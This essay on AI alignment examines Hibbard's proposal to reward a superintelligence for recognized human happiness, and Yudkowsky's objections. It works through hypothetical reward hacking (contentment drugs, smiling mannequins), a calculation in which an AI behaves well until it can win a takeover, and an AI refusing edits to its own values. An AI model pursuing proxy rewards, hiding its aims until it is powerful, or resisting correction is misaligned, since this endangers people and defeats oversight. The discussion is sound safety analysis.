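# Whether a superintelligent learner would generalize "human happiness" as its designers intended

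## The 2001 proposal and the question it raised

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning and technology. If anyone builds one, a great deal will depend on its goal. One early suggestion was human happiness. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed machines that receive a reward when they recognize that people are happy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognize happiness better than people do. Their disagreement raises the question of whether a machine that learns happiness, or any other concept, from examples will treat cases nobody foresaw as its teachers would have wished.

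Hibbard came to the subject from computer graphics. He worked at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and was the principal author of Vis5D, a program for animating weather simulations in three dimensions, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Bill Hibbard*. His proposal appeared in February 2001 as a column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*. It was prompted by a popular conference talk in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted intelligent machines in about 30 years, though Hibbard thought they would take about 100. The three-page column condenses a book draft and explains how to build a safe machine in only a few sentences. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, wrote that he had mainly meant to address the politics of safe AI and had described the technical idea informally, but critics have since examined those few sentences as if they were a detailed design.

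### Why values and not laws

Hibbard worried about how well such machines would know people. A person can know perhaps 200 others well, but a machine running in the servers of the Internet might know billions and follow the dealings among them in a single thought. Hibbard's 2002 conference paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, identified the real threat as the power this knowledge would give machines to manipulate society in ways that people could never understand.

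The best-known remedy came from Isaac Asimov's fiction. In 1942 he gave his robots three laws, under which a robot must not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, must obey human orders unless that breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous and sometimes conflict, so somebody has to judge how they apply. The laws are no safeguard if the machines judge their own cases, and human judges will be overwhelmed by the complexity of the problems that far more intelligent machines face. In the column he pictured a "super-intelligent lawyer" hunting for loopholes.

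He also compared a list of prohibitions to expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as fixed rules. Those rules had failed to produce intelligent behavior because the world is too complicated for them, and he expected prohibitions to fail for the same reason. He considered judgment an intelligent behavior, and he thought minds learn intelligent behavior through reinforcement. In his account, values, which in people are emotions, strengthen behaviors that led to good outcomes and weaken those that led to bad ones. He concluded that designers should choose a machine's values and let it learn the behavior.

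This is a good argument against a fixed rulebook but a weaker one for choosing happiness as the value, because "happy" needs as much interpreting as "harm" does, which again raises the question of who judges. Hibbard's answer in 2002 was that democracy trusts people to be the best judges of their own interests, and a machine that responds to people's own happiness leaves the judging to them. How well that works depends on how the machine determines that they are happy.

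### The two-stage design

The column proposes that people first build relatively simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. People would then hard-wire what these machines learn into more complex machines as innate values. These values would reinforce behavior that makes people happy and discourage behavior that makes them unhappy. Hibbard called the resulting attitude love.

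Each step corresponds to a standard kind of machine learning. In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers, and the program adjusts itself until its own answers match. Here the examples might be recordings of people labelled "happy" or "unhappy". The column does not specify the method, but in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard accepted that supervised learning could produce a fixed recognizer of this sort, though by then he preferred one that keeps relearning. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a numerical reward instead of right answers, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Hibbard's recognizer would supply the reward.

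Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, and there may be many other actions in between. Working out which actions earned the reward is called the credit assignment problem. Hibbard thought that minds solve it with a "simulation model", which most researchers now call a world model. This is an internal account of how things are and what one's actions would cause. A chess player who loses can trace the defeat to a bad plan twenty moves earlier because the plan included an account of what its moves would lead to. With a good enough model, the machine doesn't need to wait to see whether people end up happy. In the column's proposal, it learns to predict future happiness and uses the predictions as values too, along with predictions of measures such as health and wealth.

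A separate setting controls how much future rewards count. In the usual mathematics, a reward *r* expected *t* steps ahead counts today as γ<sup>*t*</sup> × *r*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward fifty steps away keeps about half a percent of its value; at 0.99 it keeps about 61 percent. Hibbard wanted the long term to count heavily, so that the machine would not please people today in ways that made them miserable later.

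Hibbard also saw that a machine that maximizes average happiness might gain by letting unhappy people die. If three people have happiness scores of 9, 8 and 1 out of 10, the average is 6, but it rises to 8.5 when the unhappiest person dies. In the column, he therefore rejects a single average and takes as his model a mother, who values each child and puts her effort where the need is greatest. The 2004 paper suggests continuing to count the dead at the unhappiest possible value, which would lower the average in this example to about 5.7. Hibbard also wanted machines to have no values in their own interest, except those that follow from serving people, such as an interest in predicting human happiness more accurately.

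None of these precautions changes the recognizer itself, which faces a problem common to everything that learns from examples. The problem concerns generalization, the way a system treats cases that differ from those it trained on. Suppose that every recording labeled "happy" shows a smiling person who is in fact glad. The rules "this person is smiling" and "this person is glad" then fit the labels equally well, so the learner cannot determine from the labels which one its teachers meant. If it has learned the rule about smiles, nobody will notice until it encounters someone who smiles without being glad, such as a waiter at the end of a double shift.

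Smiling is a fairly good sign of happiness. People who report being happier tend to smile more, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011). But the same entry compares such measures to poor thermometers. Many of them together can establish that Minnesota is colder than Florida, even though any one of them is a bad guide to the temperature. Such measures are therefore good enough for research that compares large groups. Hibbard's machine, however, is supposed to value each person as a mother does, so it needs a measure that is reliable for individuals.

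### What a contentment drug does to the word "happiness"

This report has so far treated the intended concept as definite. That concept is what the designers had in mind by "human happiness", including how they would judge cases they never considered. A single case casts doubt on this assumption. The machine might invent a drug that never wears off and keeps people content without causing pain or harming their health. A violinist who takes it stops practicing, loses touch with her friends and spends her days pleasantly on the sofa. Is she happy? Yudkowsky described a drug of this kind, which he called "euphoride", in a May 2003 message to Hibbard. Hibbard quotes and answers the message in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003).

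Hedonism is the view that happiness is pleasure, a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. On this view, she is very happy.

If happiness is satisfaction with one's life as a whole, whether the drug makes someone happy depends on what it does. If it lifts only her mood, she may feel fine all day and still say, when asked, that her life has gone off course. If it also changes how she judges her life, she is satisfied. But satisfaction depends partly on a person's standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone whose life rates a two by her own values might reasonably accept it, while another holds out for a nine. A drug that lowers people's standards makes them more satisfied without giving them anything else they care about. This is close to the flaw Hibbard conceded in 2012, that his machine could earn the most reward by altering people to be easier to satisfy.

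In an older sense of the word, a happy life is one that goes well for the person living it, so calling a life happy is a value judgment. The question is then what is good for someone in itself, rather than as a means to something else. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) classes wealth as a means, whereas Hibbard's column included it among the machine's values. Theories of well-being differ in how they judge the drug. A hedonist about well-being will still approve of it. Someone who thinks well-being lies in getting what one wants will need to know whether the violinist's wants before the drug count, or only those she has now. Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whatever they feel about them. Aristotle's version makes the good life one of virtuous activity, which implies that a contented couch potato like her is doing badly without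 knowing it.

The column does not determine which of these is meant. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) said he meant long-term life satisfaction, as people themselves express it, rather than immediate pleasure. He acknowledged that psychologists were still debating the definition of well-being. His choice rules out any drug that people come to regret. It does not obviously rule out this one, because the violinist may report that she is satisfied whenever anyone asks her later.

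Better questionnaires would not catch the problem either. OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) advises statistical offices to measure people's evaluation of their lives, their emotions and their "eudaimonia" separately. The term is Aristotle's, but the guidelines define it as a feeling that one is living well, so a sufficiently thorough drug could raise all three scores. The OECD also tracks knowledge and social connections, among other things, and these measures would begin to show the violinist's decline. A designer could add them to the reward, much as Hibbard added health, but someone would first have to decide that knowledge and social connections matter even for people who no longer miss them.

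### Three ways the plan could fail

If a machine of Hibbard's design put the drug in the water supply, most people would say something had gone wrong. It could be any of three distinct things, which participants in the later dispute often conflate.

The machine may never have formed the intended concept. In that case, it learned a rule about smiles and cheerful voices, and it does not represent the difference between the violinist on the drug and the violinist after a good concert. The natural remedies for this ignorance are more varied examples and a more capable learner. An appeal to superintelligence is persuasive here, because it would be strange for a system that can predict people in detail to miss a distinction that most adults draw easily.

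Or the machine may have the concept and not act on it. It may know that its designers would be appalled by the drug and would say that this is not what they meant. But its goal, in the sense that matters here, is whatever its choices work to bring about, which may not match what it knows about their intentions. If the goal is still the sign, the machine will treat their objection as one more fact to plan around. Hibbard's two steps allow this because the simple early machines produce the recognizer and the powerful later machine receives it ready-made. He does not explain in the column how anything the later machine learns about happiness would get back into the recognizer. Using predicted happiness does not help if the predictor learned to forecast the recognizer's output, since a forecast smile will then count as success. More intelligence makes such a machine better at producing smiles.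 Hibbard later argued, in 2003, that intelligence enriches simple values, and his argument has to account for a machine like this one.

The remaining possibility is that the designers' own concept of happiness does not settle the matter. Some of them may approve of the drug, some may object, and a few may have no view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows the phrase "mongrel concept" for happiness, because people use the word for different things in different contexts and often have no clear idea which they mean. A machine could then understand its designers perfectly and care only about doing what they meant, yet still find no answer, because there would be none until people decided on one. Hibbard partly recognized this in 2004, when he wrote that the details of machines' values are political issues for an informed public to settle.

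In all three cases the drug is in the water and everyone is smiling, so the machines look alike from outside. The remark that a superintelligence would surely know what happiness is answers only the charge of ignorance, not the other two. A galaxy full of smiling faces is ambiguous in the same way, since the machine might mistake the faces for happy people or might know they are not. Telling these two apart requires knowing what the machine represents about happiness and what it does when it can produce smiles or happiness but not both.

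## 2003: Hibbard argues that intelligence enriches simple values

In May 2003 Yudkowsky described a machine that could produce the signs of happiness without making anyone happy, and Hibbard explained why he thought an intelligent machine would not do this. Their exchange began as an argument about politics. On May 9 Hibbard sent his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) to two mailing lists, SL4 and AGI. SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, and the guidelines were its advice on building machines that stay friendly towards people. Hibbard complained that the guidelines left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined and gave government no role. He expected corporations to build machines that value profit, and governments to build machines that value power, unless a public movement stopped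 them. Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world on purpose and that he feared the people who would do it by accident.

The discussion went on for weeks under the subject line *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. On May 26 Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation that a government could enforce and that would improve the odds. Hibbard (2003) answered on May 29 with a draft rule for every learning machine that can perform more than a set number of operations per second, which he guessed might be 10<sup>15</sup>. The rule required such a machine to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value, as judged by an algorithm that experts in human behavior had trained, which was in effect the recognizer from his 2001 column.

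### The drug and the mannequins

Yudkowsky objected the same day that Euphoride, the permanent contentment drug, would satisfy the rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard quoted this passage in his reply on May 30.

The mannequins are a harder case for Hibbard than the violinist on the drug. People can disagree about whether the violinist is happy, but a mannequin with a molded smile and a loudspeaker feels nothing and has no life to be satisfied with, so it isn't happy under any theory of happiness. If the recognizer classifies it as happy anyway, the machine can collect its reward in a world without people. Hibbard (2006) later objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a good recognizer, but in 2003 he defended the design on other grounds.

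Yudkowsky added that the design would appear to work for as long as the machine could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried. He called this a "nice, invisible, silent kill". While people are the only source of smiles, the best way to get smiles is to treat people well. A machine that optimizes only for smiles will therefore behave much like one that optimizes for people's welfare, and its builders could watch it for years without seeing anything wrong.

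### Credit assignment and the rich picture

Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had described something unintelligent. He thought the dangers Yudkowsky imagined applied to devices that do whatever satisfies their values right now, in a tight loop of stimulus and response. In his view, intelligence exists to solve the credit assignment problem, which requires a world model.

Suppose a woman laughs at her sister's kitchen table a minute after the machine dims the lights. A learner that credits its latest action will conclude that dim lights make people happy. One with a world model can trace the laugh back to days earlier, when it encouraged her to call the sister she had not spoken to in years. It can also predict and compare the likely results of actions it has never tried. Hibbard (2002) had already argued, in an exchange with Yudkowsky the previous December headed *FAI and SSSM*, that planning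 emerges in this way from any learner that handles credit assignment well.

Hibbard also argued that a machine with a good enough world model would discover what makes people happy in the long run. It would link happiness to a loving family life, food and shelter, exercise, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness to abuse, loneliness, hunger, poor health and drug addiction. Because it acts on this model, it would promote the first group and work against the second.

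Hibbard (2003) gave two analogies for how simple values become rich ones. In a message of May 11, he wrote that babies love their mothers because of touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As a baby's mind grows, it builds a model of its mother, and those simple values connect to many others about her. He expected this to happen in "any truly intelligent AI". On May 30 he added a second analogy, his own marriage. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value that moved him, yet his model of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

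Another participant, Durant Schoon (2003), asked on May 14 why the enrichment would happen at all, and what would make it happen in the right way. He warned that a machine that followed its instructions literally might send out tiny robots to keep everybody blissful by raising their serotonin. Hibbard (2003) replied two days later that brain chemicals bring happiness only in the short term, and that an intelligent machine would learn this. That may well be true of the drugs people had in 2003, but Euphoride never wears off, and a machine that can invent drugs is not limited to existing ones.

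Hibbard said that this enrichment "is the same as the creation of subgoals". A subgoal is something pursued because it leads to another goal, so Hibbard concedes that the machine would pursue people's friendships and freedom as means to its original goal. In the same message, he described happiness as a signal in human brains and said the machine would value observing that signal.

### What the reward formula favors

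Reinforcement learning has a standard formula for the value of a plan, the expected discounted reward:

*V* = E[*r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>2</sub> + γ<sup>3</sup>*r*<sub>3</sub> + …]

Here *r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step *t*, γ is the discount already described, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. In Hibbard's design, each *r* comes from the recognizer. Friendship has no term of its own, so it can raise *V* only by causing the recognizer to detect more happiness.

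Suppose, using invented numbers, that people who live well earn the machine an average of 0.7 per step, since even happy people sleep, grieve and frown over their work. A steady reward *r* that lasts forever is worth *r* / (1 − γ), so with γ at 0.99 a world of flourishing people is worth 70. Mannequins with permanent smiles earn it 1 per step and are worth 100. But the machine has to build them first, and people will resist. Suppose the project takes *k* steps and succeeds with probability *p*, and the machine earns nothing during construction or after a failure. The project is then worth *p* × γ<sup>*k*</sup> × 100.

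If the machine has an even chance of winning, the project is worth at most 50, and the machine will keep helping people find friends and good work. If its chance rises to 90 percent and building takes ten steps, the project is worth about 81, and the machine will start building. Its values and understanding of happiness are the same in both cases. Only its power has increased, so its good behavior beforehand is poor evidence about what it will do later.

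Hibbard's precaution of counting the long term heavily makes this problem worse. With a 90 percent chance of success, a machine with γ at 0.99 will accept up to 25 steps of building without reward, and one with γ at 0.999 will accept about 250. If the machine adds up the happiness it recognizes in every face, a quintillion mannequins outweigh eight billion people so heavily that, if we ignore the delay, it would accept even a six-in-a-billion chance of success.

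Hibbard could reject this calculation only by denying that the machine maximizes its reward. But Hibbard (2003) had written much the same thing on May 26, saying that nobody can trace an AI's detailed thoughts but that it "will try to satisfy its reinforcement values". In the same message he said that values and intelligence are independent, in answer to the worry that a machine devoted to human happiness could be no cleverer than humans. But if they are independent, a better world model will not by itself make the machine value people instead of smiles.

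Hibbard also hoped that a machine with people "in the loop" would have no motive to design a successor that left them out. But the loop contains only the signs of happiness that people give off. Once something else can produce the same signs with fewer resources, the machine has a motive to leave people out.

### How a means can become an end

Hibbard plainly would not accept a good recording of his wife's voice in place of her, and neither would most people, so he must value more than the sound. At some point the value must have passed from the voice to the woman. Values often shift this way. A girl who practices the piano for her father's praise may still play at fifty, after he has died and when nobody is listening. If machines change in the same way, one that grew up among people might care about them before it could build mannequins.

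In the December exchange, Yudkowsky (2002) had given a reason to doubt this, arguing that human kindness has a particular evolutionary history. Our ancestors lived in groups whose members argued about one another's motives, and this pressure produced altruistic motives that reinforcement alone would not. A machine has no such history, so its builders must supply those motives. Hibbard (2002) replied that human morality, however complex, rests on emotions and social life, and that a machine with a value for human happiness would have a social life with humans. The example of the baby doesn't settle the disagreement, because a baby learns to love its mother with a brain that evolution prepared for the task.

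Another of Yudkowsky's arguments from that exchange helps Hibbard more. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that judges possible futures by the goals that past rewards have built up in it. He argued that once it could rewrite itself, it would delete its reward system, because further rewards could only change those goals and make it less likely to achieve them. Hibbard denied that any mind could do without reinforcement learning, but he agreed that the machine would refuse changes that harmed its values, just as no sane mother would edit her brain to stop loving her children. Here the machine acts on the goals that rewards have left behind, whereas in the mannequin objection it pursues whatever satisfies the recognizer. It will therefore protect whatever it already cares about when it learns to rewrite itself, whether that is people or smiles.

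The AI safety researcher Alex Turner developed a similar account into a general argument about machine learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward when it must choose between getting reward and finishing its task. He thought many people were wrong to expect very capable learners to become reward optimizers.

In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were about noticing trash, grabbing it and dropping it in the can. If the robot later works out that the button causes the rewards, it could seize the button, but it has no motive to, because no reward has ever strengthened a habit of acting for the sake of reward. It even has a motive to avoid the button, because rewarding itself for pressing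 buttons would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash on the floor.

The mathematics of one simple method, called REINFORCE, shows what he means. After the system takes an action *a* in a situation *s*, the training program changes the system's adjustable numbers, θ, by this rule:

θ ← θ + α × *G* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *s*, and ∇ log π gives the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. *G* is the discounted reward that followed the action, and α is a small constant. A large *G* makes the action more likely next time, and *G* has no other role. When the trained system acts, it need not calculate reward or even represent it.

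Turner argued that selecting systems that earn a lot of reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. Evolution selected for spreading genes, but it produced people who care about their friends and use contraception.

This defense undermines much of what Hibbard needs. In his design, smiles accompany reward more closely than happiness does, because the recognizer detects smiles. A machine might therefore come to value smiles for their own sake. It would not be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because it would have no interest in its reward signal, but it would still have a strong reason to build mannequins. Which of two rewarded features a learner ends up pursuing is an empirical question, and researchers have since tested it on trained networks.

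Turner's argument is also narrower than its title suggests. In September 2023 he added a note that it concerns model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust behavior directly from rewards without using a world model to plan. Hibbard's machine plans with a world model, so the formula for *V* enters into every choice it makes. Hibbard called this kind of planning the essence of intelligence, and it puts his machine outside the class that Turner's argument covers best.

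Researchers still disagree about how far the argument extends to planners. Turner expected similar conclusions for many of them and thought the answer would depend on how much a system searches while it acts. He made an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern disagreed, maintaining that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post that asks for proofs or experiments to decide the matter. The disagreement is partly about wording, since a training procedure can optimize for reward while the system it produces optimizes for something else.

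In 2025 Turner conceded that he had overlooked that language models learn about reward from the text they first train on, before any reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have thoughts about getting reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. He still expects that ordinary training alone will not turn a system into a reward optimizer.

Even a machine that had come to value friendship and family for their own sake could go wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. Hibbard's machine could similarly learn to treat family life, which makes most people happier, as an end, and might then press it on someone who was happier alone.

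### Hibbard's countercharge

Yudkowsky wrote that if he favored regulation, he would ban Hibbard's architecture as "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that a ban on reinforcement learning would make machines safe by removing their intelligence. He also thought Yudkowsky's objection was too broad, because one could raise it against any grounded definition of values.

Hibbard used "grounded" to mean tied to what one can sense. He had written on May 26 that nobody can reason intelligently about horses unless the word "horse" is connected to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. A goal such as "universal altruism" is only a string of words to a machine that has not yet learned much, and the machine needs values in order to learn. It can sense smiles and voices from the start. Hibbard thought SIAI had avoided the mannequin problem only by leaving its highest goal ungrounded, which let whoever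 built the machine interpret the goal to suit themselves.

Yudkowsky was right about a large class of goals. If the designers replace the camera with a brain scanner, the machine can feed the scanner a recording, and if they use a questionnaire, it can fill in the answers. Any instruction to make an instrument read high has this flaw, though a better instrument may be harder to fool. But Yudkowsky had no alternative ready. On May 10 he had called his theory incomplete and agreed that the lack of a full specification was alarming. He accepted that a finished theory would have to use only physical things, sensory information and computations that the machine can perform.

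But that list includes physical things as well as sensory information. A goal can be about something in the world, with the senses only providing evidence of how it is doing. Hibbard's wife, for example, is in the world, and he can tell how she is from her voice. He later proposed a design along these lines. In his list of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he describes a 2012 paper on "model-based utility functions", which score the state of the world as the machine's model represents it. A machine with such a function gains nothing by deceiving its own senses, because its model includes the deception. It would gain nothing from mannequins either if its model did not class them as happy people, but that would require it to have learned where the category ends.

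## 2006: The exchange over smiley faces and the learning of categories

Three years later, Yudkowsky was writing a chapter on AI for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). On June 4, 2006, he sent a draft to several mailing lists and asked readers to report gross mistakes (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*). Hibbard replied the next day, because the draft quoted the central paragraph of his 2001 column as an example of how designers might get a superintelligence's goal wrong. They had exchanged five messages by June 15. Their argument had moved from what a reward favors to how a machine learns the boundaries of a category.

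Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished two kinds of mistake in the published chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. In a philosophical failure, the designers aim at the wrong thing, for example by building a machine to bring about communism because they expect communism to make everyone happy. In a technical failure, the code does not do what the designers think it does. Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposal as his example of a technical failure. He imagined that a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical connections, had learned to separate smiling human faces from frowning ones. He asked whether it would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling human face. If so, a superintelligence that took its values from the network might cover the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

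### The army's tank detector

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. The researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set until it got them all right, and it then got the other half right too. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The photographs of tanks came from cloudy days and the photographs of empty forest from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

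The researchers in the story tested their network carefully enough to rule out luck, since a network that guessed would get 100 photographs right about once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. Their test also ruled out a network that had merely memorized its training photographs. But it could not reveal that the network was sorting photographs by weather, because tanks coincided with clouds in both halves of the collection. Success on examples held back from training is good evidence that a network will succeed on further examples from the same source, but it does not guarantee success on examples from elsewhere.

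The story is probably untrue. Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that he could find no first-hand report. Gwern later collected dozens of tellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that they disagree about almost every detail, including whether the sunny photographs were the ones with tanks or the ones without. In some versions the photographs differed in the angle of the shadows, and in one they differed in how the film was developed. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

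The earliest full version of the tank story that Gwern found in print is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a book that year but left out the word "legend". Jeff Kaufman quotes the article's version in *Detecting Tanks*, his own search for the story's source.

The tank story resembles real research that may have inspired it. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford built a system to recognize tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he had attended a talk on a tank-detecting network about half a century earlier. At the end, he had suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern guesses that this was Kanal's project and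 that Fredkin's suggestion turned into a fact as people retold it. Nobody has confirmed either part of the guess, but nobody has traced any version of the story to a report of the failure.

The philosopher Colin Allen, commenting on a 2012 reprint of Yudkowsky's material, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, complained that repeating this old story "hardly enlightens". The story explains a possible mistake well enough as a parable, but it isn't evidence of how often networks make such mistakes. For that, Gwern recommends real cases, such as a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros. A program that had learned to recognize cars in one collection of photographs was 57 percent accurate on that collection and 36 percent accurate on another. Its accuracy fell when the source changed, as one would expect from the parable, but it had still learned something about cars.

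### The charge of contradiction

Hibbard did not dispute the story, but he objected that he had never proposed a network like the army's, and he found the smileys absurd. On June 5 he wrote that once people can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recognizer that reads faces better than any human and won't be fooled by a smiley. Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard was promising a better algorithm without producing one. He thought the problem applied to learning from labeled examples in general, and that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks.

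Hibbard then asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting that reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, or that it could produce intelligence but not friendliness. In the first case the machine would be no threat, and in the second Hibbard saw no reason why the part of the machine that recognizes people should be so stupid. He made this point most sharply in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), a web page that Yudkowsky agreed to cite in the chapter. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming both that the machine can control the galaxy and that it is "so unintelligent that it cannot distinguish" a smiley from a human face. Richard Loosemore later built a broader objection on the same charge.

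The two assumptions are compatible in the 2001 design because the planner gets its recognizer ready-made from simpler machines. The planner can therefore be brilliant even if the recognizer is crude. The assumptions would contradict each other if one faculty did both the planning and the recognizing.

Hibbard could reply that nobody able to build the planner would settle for a crude recognizer, and he would probably be right. But people measure a recognizer's accuracy by how often it agrees with them on test cases, and they can test only the cases they have thought of. Hibbard was also right, in *Reply to AIRisk*, that even simple networks can learn to separate smileys from human faces. The designers need only add smileys to the training examples and label them "not happy". They know to do this because Yudkowsky mentioned smileys, but they would also have to think of wax figures, animated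 portraits and whatever a superintelligence might invent that no person has ever seen.

### Discriminating and classifying

Yudkowsky began his full answer, on June 12, by agreeing that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smiling person, as could an ordinary network. Two different photographs are two different strings of ones and zeros, so a program can tell them apart by comparing the strings. This is called discriminating, and it requires no information beyond the photographs themselves.

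Classifying the photographs also requires deciding which of them count as "happy", and nothing in a picture marks it as a good example. Yudkowsky illustrated this by reversing the tank story. Suppose the army had wanted a weather detector and used the same photographs and labels with a slightly different learning algorithm, but the network learned to detect tanks. Even a really intelligent network, which might well be able to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, could learn the category the army didn't want from the same evidence.

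He then gave an example with 15 training items, 3 positive and 12 negative, and 18 new items that the machine encounters after it has become superintelligent. The new items include "nanofactories", which build things molecule by molecule. The table groups his items by kind and shows the labels people want the machine to give them and the labels people fear it will give.

| Kind of item | Training items | Training label | New items | Wanted label | Feared label |
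|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | 3 | plus | 2 | plus | plus |
| Dogs | 6 | minus | 3 | minus | minus |
| Cats | 3 | minus | 3 | minus | minus |
| Boats | 2 | minus | 2 | minus | minus |
| Cars | 1 | minus | 0 | – | – |
| Smiley faces | 0 | – | 3 | minus | plus |
| Galaxies | 0 | – | 3 | minus | minus |
| Nanofactories | 0 | – | 2 | minus | minus |

The training labels don't logically restrict the labels of the 18 new items. Each could be plus or minus, so there are 2<sup>18</sup> = 262,144 ways to label them, all consistent with the training.

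A sensible learner would never consider most of these possibilities. If it labels new smiles, dogs, cats and boats as it labeled the old ones, that settles 10 items and leaves 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possibilities. If it also gives the same label to everything of one kind, it has to decide only about smileys, galaxies and nanofactories, which leaves 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. If it finds nothing smile-like in a galaxy or a nanofactory, two remain. These common-sense assumptions rule out 262,142 possibilities, and the remaining two differ only in how they label the smileys.

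The example has another gap that Yudkowsky did not mention in the email. All 12 negative items are animals or vehicles, so the rule "this is a human face" fits the training labels as well as any rule about smiles. A machine with that rule would count a man weeping at a funeral as happy. When Yudkowsky retold the example in the essay *Magical Categories* (2008), he put frowns among the negative items, which excludes the rule about faces. But a rule about upturned mouths still fits all the labels, and smileys would satisfy it too.

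### What inductive bias does

In the same essay, Yudkowsky extended the counting to photographs. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A category divides these images into members and non-members, so there are 2 raised to the power 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible categories.

A much smaller image shows why the number matters. If the image is two pixels by two, there are only 16 possible images and 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 possible categories. If a teacher labels 10 of the images, 6 remain unlabeled, and 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 categories still fit the labels. Each unlabeled image belongs to exactly 32 of those 64 categories, so a learner that gives them all equal weight can only guess whether to include it, however clever the learner is and however long it thinks. The same is true of images that are 256 pixels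 by 256, and such a learner would need a label for every possible image to avoid guessing.

Real learners do much better than this because they do not give every category equal weight. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit its training examples equally well. Nobody could learn anything from examples without one. For example, a useful inductive bias lets a child who has met two terriers recognize a spaniel as a dog. In a network, the bias may come from how its designers wire it, from a preference for simple rules, or from earlier training.

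Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the role of bias precise. Let *A* and *B* be two rules that fit the training labels *D* perfectly. Then:

P(*A* | *D*) / P(*B* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] = P(*A*) / P(*B*)

Both rules predict the labels with certainty, so the bracketed fraction containing *D* equals 1. Suppose a learner initially considers the rule "upturned mouth" ten times as likely as the rule "happy person". After a million photographs that fit both rules, it will still consider it ten times as likely. A single smiley labeled "not happy" would refute the "upturned mouth" rule, but someone has to include one in the training data.

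This is why Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can solve the problem by adding computing power. His argument supports only a limited form of that claim, that more computing power does not help a learner choose between rules when the examples and the learner's bias stay the same. His statement that a network the size of a planet would have failed on the same tank photographs goes further than this, because a larger network may have a different bias. Gwern argues that modern image networks would be unlikely to learn the weather instead of the tanks. Their design favors edges and shapes over average brightness, researchers often brighten and darken the training pictures at random, and most networks start from earlier training on a huge variety of images.

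So biases can improve, and in this case they have. Still, a bias towards edges and shapes is a poor defense against smileys, because a smiley is a drawing of a face reduced to its edges. An improvement that prevents one mistake may not prevent another, and the designers need a bias that matches their own sense of what should count, even in cases they have not imagined.

### The appeal to human agreement

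Hibbard answered on June 15 that people agree about categories and constantly rely on this agreement to understand each other. Someone who asks a photographer for a picture of the grandchildren does not have to explain that a smiley won't do. People disagree about borderline cases, and Hibbard did not expect a machine to match every person's judgment. But he thought people agree almost unanimously about what is human, and that this agreement plainly excludes a smiley made of a few molecules.

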